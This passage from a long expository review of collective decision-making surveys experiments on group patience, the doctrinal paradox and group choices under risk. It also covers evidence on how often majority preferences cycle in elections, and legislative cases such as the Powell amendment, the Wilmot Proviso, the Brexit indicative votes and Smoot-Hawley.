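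Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, got the opposite result in a field experiment with 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers divided household visits, a normal part of their job, between two days a week apart. They made this decision a week before the first day and again on that day, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. When deciding on the day, individuals gave themselves about 9% fewer visits for that day than when deciding a week ahead, and pairs gave themselves 13% fewer. A pair's bias depended mostly on its more present-biased member, but also on differences in the members' discount rates and bargaining power. The policy brief gives no margin of error for the gap between 9% and 13%.

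One task involved money and the other effort, and this difference matters. People with savings can spend money before a payment arrives, so the date of the payment needn't affect when they enjoy it, but they can't shift the effort of a day's work in the same way. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) found very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more present bias in choices about effort. The earliest payment in Rennes also came a day after the decision, so nobody there faced an immediate temptation, whereas the health workers were about to start their visits.

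But the task can't be the whole explanation, because each study compared individuals and groups on the same task. In Rennes, individuals were inconsistent about money, and joining a group removed the inconsistency. In Pakistan, joining a pair made people more inconsistent.

The straw polls probably account for part of this difference. Members had four chances to see one another's answers, and €500 was an obvious figure to agree on. The groups had largely settled by the last poll. In the final vote, 87.5% of votes repeated the member's last declared answer, but fewer than half matched what the member had chosen alone. The health workers had no comparable series of polls, and there is no equally obvious way to divide visits between two days.

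The voting rule may matter too. The median of five votes doesn't depend on how extreme the most impatient member is, but in a pair neither member can be outvoted. However, Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups that needed unanimity were more patient than groups that voted by majority, so the need for agreement doesn't make groups impatient in general. They also cite studies in which couples were more patient when deciding together than apart but still changed their answers when both dates moved back.

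*Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2016), the published version of the Rennes study, adds evidence that neither repeated choices nor choosing on behalf of others explains the groups' patience. Separating the remaining explanations would require giving groups of five a real work task, with straw polls for only some groups. For now, the Pakistani result seems the better guide for boards that must do something unpleasant today, and the French result seems better for boards that vote on future sums of money after long consultation.

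### Choosing between reasons and conclusions

Majority votes on the reasons for a decision can conflict with the vote on the decision itself, a problem called the discursive dilemma. A group can stay consistent by using a premise-based or a conclusion-based procedure, but only if its members accept one of them.

Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people about a case in which seven administrators had to decide whether an employee fitted a post that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both. Subjects chose between a premise-based procedure, which takes a majority on each requirement and would give the employee the post, and a conclusion-based procedure, which takes a majority on whether the employee meets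 both and would not. Some subjects were told that everybody wanted the post, and others that nobody did. In some versions, Bonnefon replaced the language requirement with long management experience, which young people seldom have. The table shows how many subjects preferred the premise-based procedure.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Post nobody wanted | 35% | 42% |
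| Post everybody wanted | 50% | 52% |

Simplicity had the strongest influence on which procedure subjects preferred. Most found a single vote on the conclusion simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Subjects also leaned towards whichever procedure was better for the employee.

*Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) reports two later experiments in which each person saw two versions of the same problem. Both versions had the same table of judgments, but one described employees as competent and motivated and the other as incompetent and unmotivated. The 260 participants in the first experiment were asked whether both adjectives applied, and the 244 in the second were asked whether at least one did.

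| Question | Procedure that favours the employee | Share who chose the favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and motivated? | Premise-based | 61% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated? | Conclusion-based | 55% |
| Competent or motivated? | Conclusion-based | 57% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated? | Premise-based | 56% |

In all four cases a majority chose the answer that favoured the employee, even though this meant switching procedures. Participants always saw the positive wording first, so the order might have affected their answers, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

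Bonnefon's review of this work, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011), suggests that people choose the procedure most likely to avoid the mistake they fear most. That would be sensible for a single decision, but a committee that picked its procedure after seeing the votes could give consistent reasons in every case and still treat identical cases differently. List and Pettit's group agents need a procedure that stays fixed across cases, and the subjects in these experiments were not firmly attached to one.

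The subjects were outsiders reading a table, and real members might become attached to a rule they had used for years. There is some evidence that members could learn to like premise-based decisions. Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Kameda in which mock jurors discussed the facts before committing to a verdict. Even those who disagreed with the result found it more satisfying. But many people in Bonnefon's own pilot tests couldn't apply the premise-based procedure correctly when told to use it.

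### Do groups make fewer errors under risk?

If two gambles offer the same prize, the one with the better chance of winning dominates the other, so it is the right choice. Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people could identify the dominant gamble when doing so took some reasoning.

The computer secretly chose one of two equally likely arrangements of cards. In one, the left side of the screen had four black cards and two white, and the right side had six black. In the other, the left side had two black and four white, and the right side had six white. The subject drew a card from the left, put it back, learned which colour would win a prize and chose a side for the second draw. If the first card was the winning colour, the chance of winning was 5/9 on the left and 6/9 on the right, so the subject should switch to the right.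 If it was the losing colour, the subject should stay on the left.

| | Alone | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with the cards | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| Error rate when told the odds | 9% | 3% | 0% |

With the cards, the difference between individuals and pairs could be due to chance, but groups of three did clearly better than either. Majority voting alone can't explain all of this improvement. If three people with the individuals' error rates had voted without talking, the majority would have been wrong a little over 20% of the time. But members who saw the right answer didn't always convince their partners. If they had, pairs would have been wrong only about 10% of the time.

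Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, separated the effects of discussion and voting. They had 156 students in Rotterdam choose alone, then in groups of three, then alone again, while a control group chose alone throughout. Groups that decided by majority picked the dominant gamble 64% of the time, up from 43% when their members first chose alone. Groups improved more than the controls only if someone made the argument for the dominant gamble. Members of those groups still chose better when they were alone again.

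Groups did worse on a test of the independence condition for expected utility. Members chose between a safe gamble and a risky one with a larger prize, then between the same two gambles with every chance of winning divided by four. Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choice both times. The most common violation is to choose the safe gamble first and the risky one second. Under majority rule, 56% of the groups' choices followed this pattern, compared with 39% of their members' earlier choices. Groups that had to be unanimous showed a similar increase, and the controls showed none.

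Voting can cause this increase without anyone changing their mind.

| | First choice | Second choice | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Member 2 | Risky | Risky | Yes |
| Member 3 | Safe | Risky | No |
| Majority | Safe | Risky | No |

Two of the three members are consistent, but the group makes the same inconsistent choices as the third. If all three were consistent, the group would be too, so voting here passes one member's inconsistency on to the group instead of creating a new one. Baillon and colleagues calculated that if 60% of a population were consistent and the other 40% chose like member 3, about 57% of randomly formed groups of three would be inconsistent.

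In another test of expected utility in the same experiment, groups violated the theory about as often as individuals did, as several earlier studies had also found. Discussion helped most when someone could show that an answer was wrong, and hardly at all when the choice was a matter of taste. A board may therefore learn to avoid dominated gambles without coming any closer to maximising expected utility.

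## Survey and ballot data on how often majorities cycle

Measuring how often majority preferences cycle outside the laboratory requires knowing how each voter ranks all the options, but most elections record only a first choice. If Condorcet's three voters each name a favourite, A, B and C get one vote each. The votes would be the same if voter 3 ranked the options CBA instead of CAB, even though that change would remove the cycle. Researchers therefore rely on surveys in which people rate several parties or politicians, and on elections in which voters rank the candidates.

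### What random preferences predict

Many theorists have instead estimated the frequency of cycles by assuming that preferences are random. In the impartial culture model, each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) reports that the figure rises to 8.77% for a very large electorate. A related model, which treats every possible tally of rankings as equally likely, gives 6.25%.

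More options make cycles much more likely. The table shows how often 25 voters with random rankings have no Condorcet winner.

| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

Impartial culture produces so many cycles because it makes all the options equally popular on average. Chance then decides each majority, however many people vote, and the three majorities among three options often form a cycle. If the three were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible combinations would be cycles.

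Real electorates usually lean one way, and a larger electorate makes that lean more likely to decide the result. In one version of the spatial model, voters' ideal points cluster around a centre in a bell-shaped distribution, and the candidate nearer the centre tends to win. Tideman and Plassmann fitted a spatial model to real ballots and surveys. In their simulations, cycles appeared in about 5% of elections with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. Impartial culture, which fits the data less well, instead predicts that cycles become slightly more common as voters are added.

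### National elections in 59 countries

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national elections held between 1996 and 2021. They used data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters in many countries the same questions after an election. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated parties last. They then worked out which party or candidate would win each head-to-head vote.

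Among the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner.

A survey of 1,700 people can miss a cycle or show one that doesn't exist in the whole electorate. To measure this risk, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples for each election from its original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. In Peru's presidential election, about 74% of the samples gave a consistent ranking even though the original data did not.

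The Peruvian cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey had under-represented. None of the 10,000 weighted samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. Weighting had the opposite effect for Croatia's 2007 election, where it raised the share of samples with a cycle from 1.2% to 11.4%. Weights were available for only some of the elections, so a few other results might also change. Adding random noise to the ratings and filling in missing ones did not change the overall pattern.

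One person's ratings can't form a cycle, so any cycle this method detects comes from combining people's preferences, which suits a test of majority rule. In polls that ask about candidates in pairs, a cycle could also come from respondents whose own answers are inconsistent. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, found a cycle in a poll of this kind about who should be Denmark's prime minister.

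### Why close results rarely become cycles

Several majorities can be narrow without forming a cycle. The Dutch election of 2017 had the closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so it was the Condorcet winner.

Reversing both the VVD's loss to D66 and its win over GroenLinks would create a cycle. Only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last push both results in the required direction. Someone who prefers the VVD to D66 but ranks GroenLinks last helps to reverse the loss but strengthens the win. Only about 50 respondents held the required ranking, because few people put D66, the centrist party, below parties on both sides of it. To produce a cycle, a new sample would need about 16 more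 of them, without any offsetting change among the other respondents.

Preferences therefore don't have to be perfectly single-peaked to prevent cycles. About 80% of the Dutch respondents fitted the pattern for these three parties, and the rest didn't all depart from it in the same way. A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government attributes the near-absence of cycles to voters' tendency to line up from left to right. Barbaro and Kurella's data suggest a looser structure. Ideological distance strongly predicted how people rated parties, but describing the ratings required three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%.

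Differences in general popularity also prevent cycles. If majorities always preferred the politician with the higher median rating, they could never cycle. Song compared median ratings with head-to-head results using the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians from −5 to 5. In 41,512 pairs with different medians, the politician with the lower median won only 213 times.

Song then checked every set of three politicians in 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019. Only 206 of the 181,579 sets, about one in 881, had a cycle, even counting cycles in which one of the three votes was a tie. The same politicians appear in many of the sets, so the sets provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Even so, the rate is far below the 6% to 9% that the random models predict.

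### What counts as a cycle

Some studies report that Condorcet winners are rare, but this doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Barbaro and Kurella describe work by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of 196 parliamentary elections. They also found that every election had at least one core party, which no majority would vote to replace, so the missing winners don't imply cycles among the leading parties.

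The Dutch survey shows how a definition can produce this difference. Many respondents rated two of the parties equally or rated neither. Barbaro and Kurella leave these people out when comparing that pair, so D66 wins with the support of 342 of the 938 respondents. If a win required more than half of all respondents, none of the three parties would beat another, so there would be neither a strict Condorcet winner nor a cycle.

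Exact ties have the same effect. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material* (2025) lists two parties as joint winners in Slovenia in 1996 and in Hong Kong in 2012. Ties are more common in small groups, especially those with an even number of members. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) defines a weak Condorcet winner as an option that at least half the voters prefer to each rival, and notes that single-peaked preferences guarantee only a weak winner when the number of voters is even. A board of four that splits evenly over its two best options has no Condorcet winner, even if its preferences contain no cycle.

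The measured frequency of cycles also depends on whether one counts elections or sets of three parties or candidates. In four elections, Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle among unpopular parties that all lost to the same Condorcet winner. Counting these, about 0.06% of all sets of three in their data had a cycle. This is much lower than one election in 253, or 0.4%, although it includes more cycles.

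Older estimates are higher. In a 2014 review of studies published between 1955 and 2010, Adrian van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, large and small, or 9.4%. He concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled. In *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), Gehrlein had concluded that cycles did occur in actual elections but did not seem to be widespread. The 9.4% figure probably overstates the true rate, because scholars are more likely to write about votes that contain cycles. Data sets that include every available election avoid most of this selection.

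### Ranked ballots

Ranked ballots are the most direct evidence of how often majorities cycle. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) tested a new voting method on four large collections of these ballots. The averages for the online polls include only polls with a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Average voters | Average options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
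| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33 | 9 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Across the first three collections, only 16 of 1,936 elections lacked a Condorcet winner. In their comparison with other voting methods, Todd and Volić record ties in two of the Scottish cases, so fewer than 16 may be true cycles.

These rates include elections in which more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, which automatically makes that candidate the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, therefore looked only at elections without such a candidate. Even so, only one of these 182 elections lacked a Condorcet winner.

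That election was for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021. In *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, McCune and McCune (2021) believed it contained the first documented cycle in an American political election with ranked ballots. The second came a year later in an Oakland school board race, which McCune (2023) analysed in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*.

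| Minneapolis, 2021 | Oakland, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Arab beat Gordon, 4,324 to 4,098 | Hutchinson beat Resnick, 12,421 to 12,165 |
| Gordon beat Worlobah, 3,708 to 3,635 | Resnick beat Manigo, 12,352 to 11,753 |
| Worlobah beat Arab, 4,056 to 4,037 | Manigo beat Hutchinson, 11,370 to 11,322 |

Both cycles depend on narrow margins and incomplete ballots. Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune thinks the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five. In Oakland, voters could rank everyone, but 7,913 of the 26,432 ballots named only one candidate. McCune assumes these voters were indifferent between the other two. If they had instead split like voters with the same first choice who did name a second, Resnick's lead over Manigo would shrink from 599 votes to about 115, Manigo's lead over Hutchinson would grow from 48 to about 100, and the cycle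 would remain. The Oakland cycle is therefore fairly convincing, although a small change in opinion could have removed it.

### Small groups with many options

Todd and Volić's online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. These polls are much closer in size to a committee than any national election is, and over a quarter had no Condorcet winner. Ties must be common in the smallest polls, and Todd and Volić don't separate them from cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, looked specifically for cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 nonpolitical polls. Cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

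This decline supports the spatial model's prediction that cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows, whereas under impartial culture they would have become slightly more common. The smaller polls may also have differed in other ways, such as how many options they offered or how strongly participants disagreed. The people who set up a poll on the site may not resemble the members of a standing board.

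A small group can produce complicated cycles. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three voters can produce every possible pattern of head-to-head results on up to seven options, including patterns with many overlapping cycles. Five voters can do so on up to eleven options, and possibly more. These results don't show how often real committees hold the rankings that such patterns require.

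Other ranked data of about the right size come from sources very unlike committees. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 sets of rankings from sports results, music charts and indicators such as the quality of life in different cities. From these they drew smaller elections with 30 "voters" (each a race, a day's chart or an indicator) and 15 options, and most had a Condorcet winner. The result may be relevant to a board that ranks projects by many separate measures of performance, but it doesn't concern disagreements between people.

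The low rates of cycling in national elections are an even less reliable guide to committees. Elections have few parties and candidates, and voters can usually place them roughly from left to right. A committee writing a budget can consider thousands of versions, and a member who dislikes the leading one can propose another designed to split its supporters. McKelvey's theorem concerns a choice among all such versions, so the near-absence of cycles among a handful of parties does not contradict it.

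Nobody yet knows how often boards and legislative committees have cyclic majority preferences, because finding out would require members' full rankings of the proposals before them.

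## Case histories from legislatures

Legislators rarely state a full ranking of the proposals before them, so historians reconstruct one from roll calls, speeches and letters. They then work out which proposal in each pair a majority would have preferred and check for a cycle. The political scientist William Riker used this method in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) to argue that voting produces arbitrary results. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined and rejected Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (2006) maintains that scholars have not demonstrated cycles in actual legislatures.

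### Killer amendments

Riker's best-known examples involve killer amendments. A killer amendment passes, and the bill then fails although a majority had supported it in its original form. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, list three conditions for one:

1. A majority prefers the original bill to no bill.
2. A majority prefers the amended bill to the original.
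3. A majority prefers no bill to the amended bill.

Together these conditions make a cycle. If the amendment passes and the amended bill then fails, the record supports the last two conditions, provided members voted sincerely. But the House rarely votes on the original bill after amending it, so historians need other evidence that it would have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins mention one exception, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, which came up again in its original form two months after a race-related amendment killed it.

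The bill's supporters could always save it by voting against the amendment, even if they liked the amendment's content. But they might not if they couldn't explain that vote to their constituents. All five killer amendments that scholars had previously identified concerned race, a subject on which constituents would notice a single vote.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House roll calls from 1953 to 2004 and found only five likely killer amendments, four of them newly identified. Their search would miss cycles that a majority controlled by voting strategically or by keeping the amendment off the floor.

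### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from Harlem, wanted to withhold the money from states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. On 5 July the House adopted an amendment that would do this by 225 to 192, as Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records. It then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

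Riker argued that a majority wanted school aid and that the amendment blocked it. In one version of this account, there was a natural cycle, which in simplified form requires three blocs.

| Bloc | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of aid and desegregation, mostly northern | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats who wanted aid | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
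| Opponents of federal aid, many of them Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

Other members put school aid first and opposed the amendment because it endangered the bill. The vote totals don't show the size of each bloc, but they show that at least 31 of the amendment's 225 supporters did not vote for the amended bill.

Those members may not have been sincere. The Harvard Crimson's *Powell's Amendments* described the tactic as a familiar game, in which conservative Republicans happily helped to pass an amendment that made it impossible for southerners to support the bill. If 17 of the 225 preferred the original bill to the amended one, a sincere vote would have gone against the amendment by 209 to 208. The original bill would then have beaten both alternatives, so there would have been no cycle, and the outcome would have been due to strategic voting. Some members may have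 done the opposite, voting against an amendment they liked in order to save the bill, and each of them would offset one member who voted for it insincerely.

Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, explains that Riker later dropped his claim of a natural cycle and relied on strategic voting instead. Riker then had to explain why members who wanted both aid and desegregation didn't respond by voting against the amendment, and he answered that their constituents' irrational preferences prevented them. Mackie replies that the same legislators did vote against such an amendment in 1957.

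That vote also bears on whether the House wanted school aid at all. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the House defeated the anti-segregation amendment in 1957 and then killed the school bill anyway by striking out the clause that would have given it legal force. Mackie builds on work by Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, who doubted that most southern Democrats had supported the 1956 bill even before the amendment. If they hadn't, the bill may have failed even without Powell's amendment.

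| Account | Original or no bill? | Amended or original? | Amended or no bill? | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riker, natural cycle | Original | Amended | No bill | None |
| Riker, strategic opponents | Original | Original | No bill | Original bill |
| Krehbiel and Rivers, Mackie | No bill | Either | No bill | No bill |

If everyone who voted for the amended bill would also have voted for the original, the original needed 16 more votes, most of which would have had to come from southern Democrats. Party leaders had asked members how they intended to vote, and the political scientist Lawrence Evans later collected many of the leaders' tallies. His *Whip Counts* makes available more than 650 of them, with nearly 150,000 individual positions. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found enough southern Democrats marked "yes" or "leaning yes" that the original bill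 would have passed easily.

These tallies are better evidence about 1956 than the defeat of another bill by a newly elected House a year later. They make it likely that a majority wanted the original bill, as Riker assumed. Evans and colleagues conclude that there was a cycle, but that depends on whether opponents of aid sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original. Tallies of support for the original bill do not measure that preference, and the evidence for it is weaker.

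### The Wilmot Proviso

In 1846 President James Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring northern Mexico. Northern Democrats proposed the Wilmot Proviso, an amendment named after David Wilmot of Pennsylvania, to ban slavery in any land the United States acquired. The House could provide the money alone, provide it with the proviso, or do nothing. Riker alleged a cycle among these options, which would arise from three blocs such as the following if no bloc had a majority.

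| Bloc | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antislavery northern Democrats | Money with proviso | Money alone | Nothing |
| Southern Democrats | Money alone | Nothing | Money with proviso |
| Northern Whigs who opposed the war | Nothing | Money with proviso | Money alone |

A letter or diary can help to place a member in a bloc. The blog Elektratig quotes Polk's account of a later meeting in which Wilmot was entirely willing to vote for the money without the restriction, so he ranked the money alone above nothing. But he also told Polk that if someone else moved the restriction, he "would feel constrained to vote for it". That could mean that he preferred the money with the restriction, or only that he couldn't risk opposing the restriction in public.

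New World Encyclopedia's *Wilmot Proviso* reports the full House's votes in August 1846. Members added the proviso to the funding bill by 83 to 64, refused by 94 to 78 to set the bill aside, and approved the amended bill by 85 to 80. The votes split mainly by region, not party. In these votes, funding with the proviso beat both funding alone and no funding, but Riker's cycle requires a majority that preferred no funding to funding with the proviso. Mackie's *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2003) attributes the alleged cycle to Riker's misreading of a vote in the congressional record.

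The margin was small enough that three insincere votes could have changed the result. Some Democrats hoped that the Senate would remove the proviso and return the bill, so a member could have voted for the amended bill without wanting it to become law. The cycle remains possible, but the roll calls are not evidence that it existed.

Riker also claimed that doing nothing prevailed at first, although members wanted it least. Mackie attributes this outcome to mischief and blunders. Senator John Davis, a Massachusetts Whig, held the floor so that the Senate would have to accept or reject the proviso, with no time to send the bill back. Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso* records that the plan backfired and the Senate never voted.

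In 1847 the House again passed the proviso, but the Senate passed the bill without it. The House then accepted the Senate's version because some northern Democrats switched their votes. Members who ranked the options like the antislavery Democrats in the table would have done the same, taking their second choice once the Senate had ruled out their first, so the reversal doesn't show that the House abandoned its plan for no reason.

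### Brexit: every option loses

The British House of Commons rejected the government's agreement for leaving the European Union by 230 votes in January 2019, and rejected it again in March. Members of Parliament (MPs) then took control of the timetable and held two rounds of what the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* describes as non-binding votes to test the will of the House. MPs could support as many options as they liked, but no option won a majority in either round.

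| Motion | Round | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without a deal | 1 | 160 | 400 |
| Malthouse Plan B | 1 | 139 | 422 |
| Stay in the European Economic Area, rejoin the European Free Trade Association | 1 | 65 | 377 |
| Customs union | 2 | 273 | 276 |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market and customs union) | 2 | 261 | 282 |

The first-round figures come from Offsetting Behaviour (2019), an economics blog, and the second-round figures from PoliticsHome's *Indicative votes IN NUMBERS*.

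These defeats could occur with or without a majority cycle. Suppose three equal blocs each vote only for their favourite among remaining, the government's deal and leaving with no deal. Every option loses by two to one. If the first bloc ranks the options remain–deal–no deal, the second deal–no deal–remain and the third no deal–deal–remain, the deal would still beat each rival head to head. If the third bloc instead prefers remaining to the deal, the yes-or-no votes stay the same but the majority preferences form a cycle.

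LSE (2019) claimed in a January blog post that there was a cycle among these three options in many opinion polls, and apparently among MPs as well. On this simple model, the claim about MPs depends on how many supporters of no deal thought the government's deal was worse than staying in. An MP's vote against the deal isn't enough to determine this.

Offsetting Behaviour argues instead that each motion was running against the legal default, leaving without a deal on 12 April, and that the default was the Condorcet winner because every motion lost. Yet the default had lost by 400 to 160 when MPs voted on it as a motion. The blog treats this as a joke at the Commons' expense. A simpler explanation is that MPs who voted against no deal were hoping for a delay or some other plan, so they weren't comparing each motion with the same fixed alternative.

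Other evidence suggests that MPs' views were fairly orderly. Another LSE (2019) post found that 511 of 602 MPs fitted a single ordering of the proposals. They largely agreed about which proposals were close to each other but disagreed about which part of the ordering they preferred. Sayer (2019), in *What They Don't Want*, scored the motions by how much Brexit each would deliver and also found solutions that matched the intuitive order. If every MP's full ranking were single-peaked on such an ordering, majority preferences could not cycle. But the remaining 91 MPs could matter when margins were as small as three votes, and a yes-or-no ballot doesn't show how an MP ranked two motions they rejected.

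In *Parliamentary Brexit endgame*, Tyson used MPs' votes on the Brexit deal and the other options to infer how each MP ranked them. Tyson expected a Condorcet winner, if there was one, to prevail whatever the order of votes. If majority preferences formed a cycle, Tyson expected whoever controlled the procedure to have great influence and the legal default to have an advantage.

Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian (2019) proposed a procedure that would have forced a decision. MPs would vote in rounds, dropping the least popular option each time, and choose between the last two by majority. The procedure is designed to find a Condorcet winner when voters are strategic. It would also produce a winner if MPs' majority preferences formed a cycle, so a clear result would not have shown that those preferences were consistent.

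The Commons came close to failing a different coherence test, which rules out contradictory judgments. It could not reject every way of leaving and every way of avoiding departure and then act on all those rejections, because one of the options had to happen. Each MP could still be consistent by rejecting all but a few favoured options. Delay allowed the House to put off the contradiction.

### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

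The tariff of 1930 began as a promise to farmers. Crop prices had fallen after Europe recovered from the First World War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Herbert Hoover Signs the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act* explains that Republicans proposed higher duties on imported food to give farmers the kind of protection industry already had. The bill grew to nearly two hundred pages and covered goods from clothes pins to hempseed oil.

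The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's classic 1935 account described how producers each sought protection for their own goods and left other producers' requests alone, so a general exchange of favours raised duties across the board. Later scholars pointed out that the final votes followed party lines, and some statistical studies found no significant influence from economic interests after controlling for party.

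In *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (1996), Irwin and Kroszner used Senate roll calls on particular goods, rather than the final vote, to estimate how the chance of a senator voting for a higher duty depended on the producers in the senator's state. Local producers influenced votes, but so did coalitions between senators whose states had unrelated interests, and these coalitions succeeded in raising duties. Carolina Journal's *Dispelling Smoot-Hawley's Myths* quotes one of Irwin's examples, in which Senator Reed Smoot persuaded nine senators to change their votes on sugar as part of a deal that also protected lumber, oil, cement and glass.

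The two findings are compatible, because members of a party can trade votes with each other on individual duties and then vote together for the whole package. The roll calls on particular goods are the better test of Schattschneider's account, since a single vote on the finished bill cannot show how its individual duties were agreed.

It is harder to establish whether the traders ended up worse off by their own standards, as in Riker and Brams's paradox. If every member had preferred no bill, the final vote should have defeated the tariff, but majorities in both chambers passed it. Some members may have voted for it out of party loyalty, and farm-state members might have preferred the narrower bill they had started with, but the votes are not evidence that everyone regretted the result. Smoot and his co-sponsor, Representative Willis Hawley, both lost their bids to return to Congress in 1932,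 although many other Republicans also lost their seats because of the Depression.

The evidence of a loss to people outside Congress is much clearer. *Roger Lowenstein Reviews "Peddling Protectionism"* stresses that the benefits went to particular industries in particular states, while consumers everywhere paid higher prices. Such a tariff could benefit the legislators who traded votes while harming the country.

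The theorems on vote trading let an observer infer a majority cycle from these deals only if a majority preferred the traded tariff to the one that would have emerged without trading. In the final vote, legislators chose between the traded tariff and existing law, so the result doesn't show whether such a majority existed.

### Committee chairs

Smoot chaired the Senate Finance Committee, which raises the question of how much influence a chair has. *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (Berry and Fowler, 2018) compares the same members when they held different positions. Comparing chairs with their colleagues would be misleading, because unusually capable members may be more likely to become chairs. The study measures members' effectiveness as legislators, the campaign contributions they received and how much lobbyists appeared to value access to them.

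Berry and Fowler's *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought* (2016) reports similar research on how federal spending reaches members' districts. Berry and Fowler's *The power of committee chairs* summarizes both papers' findings that an ordinary seat, even on a coveted committee, generally adds little to a member's influence, but that a chair matters more than scholars had thought.

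This fits the theory that power comes from controlling proposals, since ordinary committee members share the committee's jurisdiction but don't run it. More money for a chair's district could also come from favours that other members owe, or from officials who want to please the chair. It doesn't show that chairs get whatever they want, as the agenda setter does in Ali and colleagues' theorem. Congress also has many chairs with different aims, so even strong chairs wouldn't give it one consistent goal.

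### Is Congress a "they" or an "it"?

Courts often ask what Congress intended by a law. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected in 1992 that Congress is a "they," not an "it." Its members have many intentions, and there is no neutral way to combine them. The text that passes depends partly on who set the agenda, and another majority might have preferred a different one.

Some House members voted for the Powell amendment because they wanted to end segregation, and others, by many accounts, because they wanted to defeat school aid. Combining their motives gives no sensible answer to what the House intended.

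Doubts of this kind are widespread in law. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds them in several schools of interpretation that otherwise disagree, including textualism, which relies on a statute's words, and Legal Process purposivism, which relies on a purpose that a judge can reasonably attribute to the statute. They agree that Congress has no actual intention about the kind of hard question that usually reaches a court. Judges still make claims about its intentions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for example, supports a version of the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine that assumes Congress doesn't mean to hide grants of major powers in obscure language. Postell examines this version in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*

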